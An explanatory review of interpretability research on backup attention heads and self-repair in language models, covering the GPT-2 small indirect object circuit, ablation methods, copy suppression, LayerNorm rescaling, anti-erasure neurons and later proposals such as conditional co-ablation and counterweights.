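# Backup heads and self-repair in language models

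## The indirect object circuit, its backup heads and Nanda's questions

Self-repair is the partial recovery of a language model after researchers disable one of its components, usually an attention head, which moves information from earlier words in a text to the current one. When researchers disable an important head, later parts of the model often change their output and restore some of what was lost. A backup head contributes little until other heads are disabled, then takes over their function. Self-repair matters to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out which parts of a neural network do what, because the field's standard test is to disable a part and look for damage. Self-repair can hide that damage and make an important part seem unimportant.

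Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, first described backup heads, in a small model doing a simple grammatical task. Researchers have since disagreed about what these heads are. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, treat them as dormant spares that take over when the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the apparent takeover is ordinary computation, already under way in the undamaged model. Both later papers test their interpretation on the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped.

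### The task and the circuit

The model is GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019. It is tiny by today's standards, with 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a score, called a logit. A final step turns these scores into probabilities.

In between, the model keeps a running sum for each position in the text, called the residual stream. Every component reads from this stream and adds its output to it. LayerNorm rescales the stream to a standard size before each component reads it, and again before the model computes the logits. Within a layer, the 12 heads run in parallel, and then a block of neurons called the MLP processes each position separately. One set of weights in a head determines which earlier positions it attends to, and another determines what it writes when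 it attends to them. Head 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

The task is indirect object identification, or IOI. For example, the correct way to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" is with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and measured the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the wrong one. Across 100,000 sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. A difference of 3.56 makes the correct name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

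A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. Wang and colleagues traced the model's computation backwards from the output and found 26 heads that together do roughly this.

| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record at each word which word came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Mark that a name has occurred before, and where |
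| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Mark the same thing by another route |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Steer the name movers away from the repeated name |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Copy the remaining name to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Push that name's logit down |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Copy the name once the name movers are gone |

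Duplicate token heads attend from the second "John" to the first "John" and output its position. Induction heads get the same information by attending from the second "John" to the word after the first "John", where previous token heads have copied information about the preceding word.

The S-inhibition heads collect this information at the last word of the sentence and pass it to the name movers, which attend less to "John" as a result. The signal mostly carries the position of the repeated name and, to a lesser extent, its identity. When Wang and colleagues reversed both parts, the logit difference dropped to −3.16 and the model answered "John".

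Name movers copy whatever name they attend to. Wang and colleagues checked this by computing what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. The name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The two negative heads attend in the same way but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues guessed that this protects the model against confident mistakes. Later researchers studied the behaviour as "copy suppression".

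### Ablation, and how to measure repair

To ablate a head is to overwrite its output while the model runs. Researchers mostly choose between three replacements:

- Zero ablation puts in a vector of zeros.
- Mean ablation puts in the head's average output over some set of texts.
- Resample ablation puts in the output the head had on one other text.

Replacing a head's output with zero is the crudest choice. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, and zero removes that constant along with the information the head carries. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) repeats the objection that there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral value for the model.

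Wang and colleagues therefore used mean ablation. They computed the average on sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice. An average over ordinary IOI sentences would still have included the information that some name was a duplicate, which the model uses to find the answer. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that the IOI circuit matched the full model less well under resample ablation than under mean ablation. Percentages from different kinds of ablation are therefore not strictly comparable, though Ahmad and colleagues try to place all three kinds on a single scale.

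Self-repair appears as a difference between the total and direct effects of ablating a component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines both in terms of causal inference. The total effect is the change in a logit when later components can change in response to the ablation. The direct effect is the change when every other component's output is held at its original value. The direct effect is easy to compute because the final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, so each output adds a separate amount to the logit as long as the LayerNorm scale is held fixed.

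One would expect an ablation to cost at least the direct effect. It removes the component's own contribution, and it also deprives later components of an input they may need. McGrath and colleagues found the reverse for most prompts and layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, where ablation cost less than the direct effect. (The paper's title is their name for a later attention layer that grows in effect after an earlier one goes.)

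Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turn the gap into a formula:

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to the logit of the correct token. Ablating it brings that contribution to about zero, so the logit would fall by 0.5 if nothing later responded. If it falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and later changes have made up for three fifths of the loss. The result can also be negative for a head that was helping, which means later components got worse without it. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage and set it aside.

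The formula does not identify the mechanism. A backup head that starts to copy the name, a negative head that stops suppressing it and a shift in the LayerNorm scale could each produce the same 0.3. Much of the later dispute is about how much of that number to attribute to each mechanism.

### Eight heads after the knockout

Wang and colleagues had found the name movers with their own technique, path patching. They ran the model on an IOI sentence and swapped in one head's output from the three-name version, but only along routes that reach the logits without passing through another head. The drop in logit difference estimates the head's direct contribution. MLPs along these routes may still respond to the swap, so the measure is slightly looser than McGrath and colleagues' direct effect. On the intact model, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 made the largest positive contributions.

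Every class in the circuit had several members, and Wang and colleagues wanted to be sure they had not missed any name movers. They ablated the three they had found all at once, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. If these three heads did all the copying, the model should have lost most of its ability to do the task.

They ran path patching again on the damaged model. Heads that had contributed only slightly before now contributed the most. The negative heads worked against the correct name less strongly, and one of them, head 10.7, now supported it. The 5% figure therefore reflects both of these changes.

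Wang and colleagues chose eight heads from the new list as the backup name movers, a selection they describe as arbitrary. Each head had an effect above 2% and belonged to no other class. This excluded some S-inhibition heads that also had a positive effect after the knockout.

In the intact model, four of the backup heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Heads 10.2 and 11.9 attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 attends more to the first "John" and copies it, which is the wrong answer. Head 9.7 attends to the second "John", but the paper is inconsistent about what it does next. According to the main text, it copies the name; according to the appendix, it writes negatively, which would presumably make the model less likely to predict that name. The description "spare name mover" therefore fits the first four heads well, but the others less well.

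Heads 9.0 and 9.7 are listed as backups, but they cannot have been reacting to the knockout of the name movers. They sit in the same layer as two of the name movers and one layer before the third, so nothing the name movers write can reach them. Their output is exactly the same before and after the knockout. Only the way later MLPs and the final LayerNorm treat that output can change.

To measure how much each backup head mattered, Wang and colleagues isolated the circuit by ablating everything outside it, removed the name movers, and then removed six of the backup heads one after another. The logit difference fell from 2.11 to 0.81. Removing head 11.2, which normally copies the wrong name, caused the largest single drop, 0.42. The size of each drop depends on the order of removal, so these figures are only a rough guide. In a separate test, heads 9.0 and 11.9 contributed about 0.04 each.

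Gong and colleagues repeated the basic experiment in 2026 with zero ablation and a single sentence pattern. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, or about 11%. The joint direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68, so together they were already helping before the ablation. The original finding therefore holds under a harsher ablation, with a somewhat larger loss.

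### The completeness test

The backup heads exposed a weakness in how researchers check a circuit. The usual test is faithfulness, which means ablating everything outside the proposed circuit and seeing whether the circuit can still do the task. The full model scored 3.56, and the 26-head circuit came within 0.46 of that. A smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1, so faithfulness alone would favor leaving the backup heads out.

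Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem by imagining a model with two identical circuits running in parallel, either of which is enough to produce the answer. A researcher who finds only the first has a perfectly faithful explanation but has missed half of the mechanism. Removing the first circuit from both the explanation and the model reveals the omission, because the explanation is then empty while the model still produces the answer with the second circuit.

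Their completeness criterion generalises this. Write F for the average logit difference, M for the full model, C for the circuit and K for any set of heads within the circuit. The incompleteness score is

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

and it should be small for every choice of K. A good explanation has to match the model when both are damaged in the same way.

There are too many possible sets K to try them all, so Wang and colleagues sampled. The full circuit had small scores when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. The smaller circuit did much worse on these tests, which is the best argument for including the backup heads. They then searched greedily, repeatedly drawing a few heads at random and adding to K the one that changed the circuit's performance most. The worst score they found this way was 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.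 Under this search, the full circuit did no better than the smaller one.

That is a serious failure, and Wang and colleagues could not explain it. The four sets they list all mix late heads with earlier ones, including induction and previous token heads. The score measures only the size of a mismatch, so it doesn't prove that there are further backups. It does show that the 26 heads fail to predict how the model responds to some kinds of damage, and that the problem extends beyond the copying step.

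Gong and colleagues ran a narrower version of the test, in which K was always the three name movers. They compared how much this removal lowered the performance of the full model and of each circuit. The mismatch was 0.47 for a circuit without backup heads and 0.30 for the documented one. It was 0.24 when the backups were instead the eight heads whose ablation effect grew most once the name movers were gone. Only four of those eight are on the 2022 list, so the backup class is evidently not sharply defined.

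### Nanda's questions

At the end of 2022, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, published a list of 200 open problems to draw newcomers into the field. Several of them extend the IOI work, and five concern backup heads and related heads.

In Problem 2.18, Nanda asks whether the earlier heads in the circuit (duplicate token, induction and S-inhibition) also have backups, and whether ablating them reduces performance as much as expected or something else compensates. He graded this as a beginner's problem that would take a few days to two weeks. In Problem 2.19, which he graded one level harder, he asks "is there a general pattern for backup-ness?"

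The other three problems are about causes and scope. In Problem 2.22, Nanda asks what the name movers, negative heads and backup heads do outside IOI, and whether the negative heads ever help the model's prediction. In Problem 2.23, he asks under what conditions compensation occurs, and whether dropout is responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, and Wang and colleagues had suggested that the model learned to tolerate missing parts because of it. Problem 2.24 is to test that idea on GPT-Neo, a model the same size as GPT-2 Small but trained without dropout, by looking for backup heads and ablating its name movers to see what happens.

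Nanda notes in Problem 2.21 that GPT-Neo seems to solve IOI differently, through its MLPs, which complicates the proposed test. If GPT-Neo turned out to have no backup name movers, the reason could be this difference rather than the lack of dropout.

On 19 July 2024 Nanda added a note saying that the list was two years old and fairly out of date, and that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems to work on. He noted, for example, that it lacked sparse autoencoders, a tool for splitting a model's internal activity into more interpretable pieces. By then several papers, including one of his own, had taken up the questions about backup heads.

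## The view that spare components take over when others fail

When Wang and colleagues removed three heads that copied the answer in GPT-2 small, other heads copied it instead. The natural reading is that the model has spare heads. It is harder to explain why training would produce them, because training rewards accurate next-token prediction, and a head that is useful only when another is missing does not improve an intact model's predictions.

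Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes backup heads to form. If a model relies on a single head for some job, its predictions get worse whenever dropout disrupts that head, so training should favor models in which several heads can do the job. They did not test this hypothesis. They also thought it unlikely that training would produce perfectly redundant parts. Heads that look like duplicates on one narrow task may do different things on other text.

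### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found compensation in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and tracked the logit of the model's most likely next token.

For each prompt, they ran the intact model and computed the direct effect of every attention layer and MLP layer. They then replaced one layer's output with its output on a different prompt, let the later layers respond, and computed the direct effects again. Because a single replacement gives a noisy result, they averaged over 15 other prompts. Comparing the two sets of direct effects shows where the compensation happens.

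In one example, McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18. Attention layer 20 then raised the top token's logit much more than before, while the other later attention layers barely changed. In the intact model, many late MLP layers lowered that logit, an effect the researchers call erasure. After the ablation, these layers lowered it less.

McGrath and colleagues measured the total response by adding up the changes in all later layers, then compared it with the direct effect of the ablated layer. At middle layers, the growth in attention and the reduced erasure together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation was incomplete, on average, for every attention layer past layer 13.

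Compensation tracked the loss from ablation most closely at layer 23, where it explained 92% of the variance across prompts. This does not mean that the model recovered 92% of the logit. The result is also poor evidence for spare components, because almost all of the compensation at layer 23 came from MLP layers erasing less. Attention layers contributed more when the ablation was earlier in the model.

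McGrath and colleagues use a toy model to separate the two kinds of response. An input u sets a component x, so that x = u in the intact model, and the output is

y = x + f(x, u)

Suppose a researcher sets x to zero and the output does not change. Two simple choices of f would produce this:

- Erasure: f = −x. The output is zero before and after the ablation, because f always cancels x.
- Self-repair: f = 0 when x = u, and f = u otherwise. The output is u before and after, because f supplies the missing value.

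Only the self-repair function describes a spare. It also requires a more complex mechanism than cancelling x, which a later component can do just by reading x. To replace x, the component must get u by a path that does not pass through x, and its output must depend on whether x is present.

The increase in attention layer 20's contribution to the right token looks like the self-repair function, but an attention layer contains many heads. The layer's total contribution would rise if a head began to promote that token or if one stopped suppressing it. McGrath and colleagues studied only whole layers, so their results are consistent with either explanation.

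### What the result means for dropout

McGrath and colleagues show that compensation can arise without dropout. They write that they disprove the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have played a part in GPT-2 small, since the same behavior can have different causes in different models, and dropout might strengthen a tendency that exists anyway. The two studies also differ in model size, task and the size of the part removed. A direct test would be to train two copies of one model, identical except for dropout, and compare how much their backup heads restore.

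The Hydra effect is harder to explain in a model trained without dropout, because it protects the model against a kind of damage that never occurs in use, which looks like a waste of parameters. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come during training. If gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, occasionally breaks a component, a network that tolerates broken components would do better. They call this "natural dropout".

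They present this as conjecture, listing it among their open questions alongside the suggestion that superposition (when a network packs more features into its activations than it has dimensions) is responsible. They ablated components only after the model was trained, so their experiments cannot show whether components break during training or whether backups form in response.

### Iterative inference

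Rushing and Nanda discuss an explanation of self-repair that they call the iterative inference hypothesis, which draws on earlier work on networks with residual streams. Under this hypothesis, each layer starts from a provisional answer in the residual stream and reduces its error. The explanation does not require the model to have been damaged in the past. It fits the observations that the correct token's logit builds up over many layers and that models remain fairly accurate without their last layer.

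For IOI, the hypothesis is that earlier heads write a signal that a name needs copying. Many later heads can respond to it, and the earliest of these copies the name. That head probably also writes a second signal that the name has been copied, and the heads after it then contribute little. If a researcher ablates the head that did the copying, the first signal is still in the residual stream but the second is absent, so a later head copies the name.

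On this account, the backup heads are ordinary name movers that happen to come late in the model. The model has spares because many heads learned to do similar things, and its robustness is a by-product. That makes this account the most plausible version of the spare-parts view, but also a less distinctive one, since no head exists to replace another.

As one of three pieces of evidence, Rushing and Nanda found cases in ordinary text, outside the IOI task, where the backup heads move names when nothing is ablated. They don't report how common these cases are, but the cases count against the idea that these heads are idle until something fails.

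They also fed the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers read, and the backup heads began to move names on IOI. The input that activates the name movers is therefore enough to activate the backups too. The experiment is less informative about what normally keeps the backup heads inactive. As Rushing and Nanda note, the swap is equivalent to zero-ablating every head and MLP layer in between, so it removes much more than the name movers' output.

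The remaining evidence comes from a larger model, GPT-2 Medium. Rushing and Nanda added three times the output of head 21.1 to the residual stream that feeds the same head. The head's direct effect fell, and fell further when they added more. They call such heads self-repressing, and suggest that the output may include a signal that the task no longer needs doing. But they also found heads whose direct effect rose under the same treatment, and others whose direct effect sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

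They report, as anecdotal evidence against the hypothesis, that previous token and induction heads do not seem to undergo self-repair. They also point to the S-inhibition heads, which belong to a circuit of several dependent steps that later layers could not easily repeat. Perhaps some tasks are so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them, and others are too complex to do in pieces.

The hypothesis also does not fit two of the eight backup name movers. Heads 9.0 and 9.7 come too early in the model to read a completion signal from the name movers.

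*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that bears on the completion signal. The team ablated heads that retrieve the correct name in IOI in Pythia, a family of open models, and certain later heads contributed more. They then restored the retrieval heads and removed those heads' output from the input of the later heads only, so every other component still received it. If the later heads were responding to the absence of a signal they read directly, their contribution should have risen again. It hardly changed, and in some cases fell slightly.

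The simplest form of the hypothesis, in which a backup head reads a completion signal directly from the name movers, is poorly supported in these models. Such a signal could still travel through intermediate components, and Gupta and colleagues think the backups respond to changes in the wider computation.

### Conditional co-ablation

In July 2026 Gong and colleagues turned the idea of a spare into a method for finding one. Ablating heads one at a time is likely to miss backups, because a backup matters little while the main heads are working. They make the point with a small construction in which the model's output depends on

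q + (1 − q)a

Here q is 1 when the main heads are present and 0 when they are gone, and a is 1 unless a researcher ablates the backup. When q is 1, the expression equals 1 whatever a is, so ablating the backup has no effect. When q is 0, the output depends entirely on a. In the intact model, no measurement of this backup alone could distinguish it from a head with no function.

Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each head twice:

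1. Ablate the head in the intact model and record how every logit changes.
2. Ablate the three name movers and take the resulting logits as a new baseline.
3. Ablate the head as well and record how every logit changes from that baseline.
4. Reduce each set of changes to one number for its size, and subtract the first number from the second.

The size is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Changes to the logits of likely tokens therefore have the most influence, and shifting every logit equally has no effect. A high score means the head matters more once the name movers are removed. The calculation does not use the correct answer or a list of known backups.

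Gong and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 small with 96 prompts at a time. The intact model's logit difference was 2.57, lower than the 3.56 in the original study, perhaps because they used only one sentence pattern. The losses they report, measured in logits, are therefore best compared with 2.57.

The ablations show redundancy between the three name movers and the eight documented backups. Removing the backups lowered the logit difference by 0.30, about as little as removing the name movers (0.28). Removing all eleven heads lowered it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the effects of removing each head individually.

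The ranking's ROC-AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen head of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.941. The best standard method that uses only the intact model was AtP* GradDrop, a gradient-based estimate of each head's importance, which scored 0.665.

The result depends on which heads are missing. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and disturbance to the output. With those sets missing instead of the name movers, the score fell to about 0.40. A change in LayerNorm does not explain the ranking either, because the backups kept about 80% of their growth when its scale was held fixed.

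The test is somewhat circular, however, because Wang and colleagues had picked the eight backups for their contribution after the name movers were removed, which favors a method that measures heads in the same condition. Gong and colleagues therefore built another reference set from the intact model alone, looking for heads that attend to the correct name and have weights suited to copying it but contribute little. They found five, three of them on the 2022 list, and conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this set.

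A different comparison is more of a problem for them. They also ranked heads by how closely the strength of their output rose and fell with that of the name movers, with nothing ablated. This "co-activation" ranking scored 0.93 on the original list. Real backups are evidently not perfectly dormant like the one in the construction, and one can learn a good deal about which heads they are from the intact model.

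### How much of the repair the backups carry

Finding the backups does not show that they do the repairing. After the knockout, the eight backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68, a gain of 1.11. Gong and colleagues found that the contribution of the remaining 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, a gain of 1.16, so about half of the compensation from attention heads came from outside the documented backup group. Those 133 heads include the two negative heads, and a weakening of their opposition also counts as a gain.

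The backups also responded gradually, with no threshold at which they switched on. When Gong and colleagues scaled the name movers down in steps of a quarter, the backups' output and importance rose at each step. Ahmad and colleagues interpret heads that respond this way as counterweights, already coupled to the name movers in the intact model.

The best evidence that the backups' response matters comes from a freezing test. Gong and colleagues ablated the name movers but held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, so that they could not respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, which is 22% of its original value and twice the loss from the ablation alone. This further drop is only about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added, presumably because later components made up for part of the loss.

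They ran the same test on the top eight heads from each of several rankings. They also added each group to a circuit without backups and measured how far incompleteness fell from 0.47.

| Eight heads chosen by | Documented backups among them | Logit difference lost when frozen | Incompleteness of the circuit with them added |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2022 list | 8 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Conditional co-ablation | 4 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
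| Effect after the knockout, without subtraction | 1 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Co-activation | 3 | 1.97 | 0.40 |
| AtP* GradDrop | 0 | 1.36 | 0.31 |
| Random choice | 0.25 on average | 0.27 | 0.50 |

Conditional co-ablation does well in both tests, but neither test is specific to backup heads. Freezing the AtP* heads caused a drop of 1.36 although none of them is a documented backup, and the group that made the circuit most complete contained only one documented backup.

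Gong and colleagues reply that removing a well-chosen group of heads should also do the same damage as removing the real backups. They removed the name movers together with each group, then compared the resulting logit difference with the one left after removing the name movers and the eight documented backups. The average gap was 0.99 for conditional co-ablation, 1.79 for co-activation and 2.70 for AtP*. They describe 0.99 as a close match, which seems generous because removing the name movers and the documented backups lowers the logit difference by 1.30 in total, and random groups came within 1.24.

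Gupta and colleagues provide support from larger models. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the ten retrieval heads with the largest direct contributions and traced the resulting 0.97 logits of repair to their sources. Heads that had been suppressing the correct name contributed 0.32 by suppressing it less. Other heads and MLP layers contributed 0.51, and the final normalization contributed most of the rest. Reduced suppression by these heads therefore accounted for only about a third of the repair, although the 0.51 may include MLP layers erasing less as well as heads taking over.

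They also ran a freezing test on six Pythia models, from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each model they chose the heads that accounted for most of the positive response to the ablation and held them at their outputs from the intact model. With these heads frozen, the ablation lowered the logit difference by a larger amount in every model. In the largest model, the ablation removed 0.85 logits of direct contribution. The logit difference fell by 0.58 when the heads could respond and by 0.88 when they were frozen, so there was no net repair without their response.

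## The view that compensation is a side effect of ordinary computation

The freezing tests show that later heads have to change their output for the model to recover, but not that those heads exist to replace anything. An ablation alters the residual stream that every later component reads, so later outputs will usually change whether or not the change helps. On the side-effect view, some of these changes happen to raise the correct answer's logit, and researchers call the result repair. Rushing and Nanda write that they first assumed models repair themselves intentionally, but became more doubtful after finding that some of the repair came from LayerNorm, which only rescales the residual stream.

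### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 is one of the two negative heads in the IOI circuit, where it lowers the logit of the correct name. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what it does on ordinary text. Given "All's fair in love and", earlier components of GPT-2 small predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which leaves more probability for "war". In general, the head lowers a token's logit when earlier components predict that token and it already appears in the text.

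Much of the evidence comes from the head's weights. For 95.72% of tokens in the vocabulary, when the head's input predicts only that token, the weights make the head attend to it more than to any other. In 84.70% of cases, a token the head attends to is among the ten whose logits it lowers most. McDougall and colleagues then removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and what remained accounted for 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions across a sample of web text. The head therefore has a function in the intact model, so we need not suppose that it developed for repair.

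This job explains repair without any further mechanism. If the name movers stop predicting "Mary", head 10.7 has less to suppress, so it attends less to "Mary" and lowers its logit less. To check this, the researchers gave both negative heads the name-mover output from a text without a repeated name. The heads had attended more to the correct name, but now attended about equally to both names, with a gap of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

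They also measured how ablating the name movers changed each later head's direct contribution to the logit difference. The two negative heads accounted for 39% of the total change, and other heads, including the backups, accounted for the rest. This calculation leaves out LayerNorm.

When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and lower its logit, while backup heads attend to it less than they otherwise would. Ablating the name movers reverses both responses, and both changes raise the correct name's logit. So a backup head's compensation may also be a side effect of its ordinary computation, if the name movers normally reduce its attention to the name.

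It is less clear what restrains the backup heads. The part of the name movers' output that raises the logit of "Mary" is a single direction in the residual stream. When McDougall and colleagues removed that direction from what the later heads use to decide where to attend, most backup heads barely changed. Those heads must be responding to something else, which the researchers did not identify. Even head 10.7 relied slightly more on the rest of the name movers' output than on this direction. Copy suppression explains the negative heads well but not completely, and it does not explain the backup heads.

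Weaker suppression can repair more of the damage when the intact model contains more suppression to begin with. Gupta and colleagues found that two suppression heads in Pythia-410M lower the logit difference by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its value. In Pythia-12B, the reduction is about 0.2 logits, or 5%. They ablated enough retrieval heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution from each model. Weaker suppression made up for about 73% of that loss in the smaller model and little more than 10% in the larger one.

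Their freezing test supports this. In Pythia-410M, an ablation that removed 0.80 logits of direct contribution slightly raised the logit difference. With the backup heads frozen, the same ablation lowered the logit difference by 0.08, and with the suppression heads frozen too, it lowered it by 0.73. About three quarters of the repair in that model therefore depended on the suppression heads. In Pythia-12B, freezing the suppression heads too lowered the logit difference by only a further 0.14.

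The reason suppression develops is uncertain. One suggestion from McDougall and colleagues is that heads in earlier layers copy words too readily and negative heads correct them. *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) reports that copying develops first, which fits this suggestion. Early in training, Pythia-160M prefers the repeated name in IOI and chooses correctly between the two names only 32% of the time. Heads that copy the repeated name are already active, but the head that later suppresses that name gives it less than 1% of its attention. In Pythia-160M and two larger models, transplanting the mature suppression head into the early version of the same model produced 35 to 68% of the improvement that training eventually brought. This evidence is indirect, because the transplanted head lowers the wrong name's score and head 10.7 lowers the right one's, but it does show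 that suppression can be useful to an undamaged model.

### LayerNorm

LayerNorm can produce repair even when no later component responds. Write r for the final residual stream, L for the vector that reads off the correct token's logit, and S for the scale by which LayerNorm divides. Then

logit = (r · L) / S

Suppose the ablated head sits at the very end of the model, so that only LayerNorm follows it. The ablation changes the stream by ΔH and the scale from S to S′:

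new logit = (r · L) / S′ + (ΔH · L) / S′

Rushing and Nanda measure direct effects at the original scale, so the change in the head's direct effect is (ΔH · L) / S. Substituting this and subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the ablation shortens the residual stream, S/S′ is greater than 1, and the contribution of everything still in the stream is scaled up by that ratio. For example, if the logit is 15, the ratio is 1.02 and the ablated head contributed 0.5, rescaling adds 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 to the logit and removing the head subtracts 1.02 × 0.5 = 0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.50, although no other component has taken over the head's role.

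The repair from normalization grows with the size of the logit, so it matters less for IOI. The relevant quantity there is the difference between the logits of two names, which is about 3.56 in GPT-2 small, and the same ratio would restore only 0.07. In GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues found that normalization never restored more than 0.21 logits, however many heads they ablated.

The stream tends to shrink because a head that strongly predicts the right token often writes in the same direction as other components. Rushing and Nanda tested head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The ratio was above 1 for 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Only LayerNorm follows this head's layer, and zero-ablating another head in the layer sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though that head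 had been adding to it.

Across models, they estimate that LayerNorm restores around 30% of a head's direct effect, a figure they call directional rather than precise. It covers only the tokens where each head matters most, and they capped each token's share between 0 and 100% because the raw fractions were sometimes extreme. They note that, because of the capping, the result could partly mean that LayerNorm restores more than the whole direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere in the paper they describe 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. In the worked example, LayerNorm restores 58% of the direct effect but accounts for all of the repair.

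They advise keeping the model close to its normal state, for instance by avoiding zero ablation or by freezing the LayerNorm scale during ablation. They also suggest path patching.

Freezing the scale also makes backup heads easier to find. When Gong and colleagues froze it in their co-ablation search, the ROC-AUC rose from 0.941 to 0.983, because the apparent growth of other heads shrank more than that of the backups. Most of the backups' response therefore comes from something other than the change in scale.

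### Anti-erasure neurons

McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers erase part of what earlier layers write. Rushing and Nanda traced this to individual neurons. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later neuron that depends on it adds −0.7x. If ablating the first component also removes the neuron's −0.7x, the logit falls by only 0.3x. The first component's direct effect was x, so the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. The arithmetic is the same as for copy suppression, with a neuron in place of an attention head.

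The neuron can compensate for an ablation only if it depends on the ablated component. If a third component drives both, the neuron keeps subtracting 0.7x after the ablation.

In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda ablated head 10.11 and examined the tokens where the final MLP layer repaired most. The neuron responsible for the most repair had usually been lowering the correct token's logit, and lowered it less after the ablation. The layer as a whole almost always raised that logit, so measuring only the whole layer would have hidden the neuron's lowering effect.

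A few neurons can produce much of the repair. When Rushing and Nanda ablated head 30.8 in Llama-7B, the top neuron of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. They also observed anecdotally that a handful of neurons often matched nearly all of the layer's repair.

Focusing on the top neurons makes the mechanism look tidier than it is. These neurons were picked after the response was measured, which favors large values. About 40% of the neurons in the layers studied also changed slightly, and many of those changes cancelled out. In Llama-7B, typically only the top-ranked neuron was an eraser.

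The neurons that contribute to repair also differ from prompt to prompt. For head 10.11, no neuron was among the ten strongest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens where the head was repaired most. This fits poorly with the idea of a dedicated spare, which should presumably respond whenever the head is missing. Rushing and Nanda suggest that different neurons suppress different tokens, which would explain the variation.

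### Counterweights

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed that all these cases follow one rule. Under this rule, a later component in the intact model offsets a fixed proportion of an earlier component's effect, and ablating the earlier component only reduces this offset. An ordinary ablation cannot test the proposal because it compares only two states, and a component that switches on could look the same in both as one that responds in proportion.

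They therefore varied the signal in steps. Four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, classified statements as true or false. Each statement had a counterpart that differed in one fact and had the opposite answer. In each model, the researchers found one or two neurons, which they call the core, that accounted for 53 to 57% of the measured effect on the answer.

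Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. The researchers set the neuron to

m + dose × (a − a′)/2

At a dose of +1 the neuron has its normal activation. At 0 it no longer distinguishes the two statements. At −1 it has the partner's activation, so its signal favors the wrong answer.

At each dose they measured the contribution E of later "directions", mostly single neurons and some parts of attention heads. They gave the direction the activation it has on the partner statement and recorded how much the right answer's lead shrank. Their law is

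E = own + γ × dose

Here "own" is the contribution that remains when the core carries no signal, and γ is the slope. A direction with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

For one late neuron in Mistral, "own" and γ are both about −0.4. The neuron contributes −0.8 in the intact model, −0.4 at dose 0 and roughly 0 at dose −1. A researcher who compared only the intact model with dose 0 would report 0.4 of compensation, but at dose 0 the neuron still pushes against the right answer, only less strongly.

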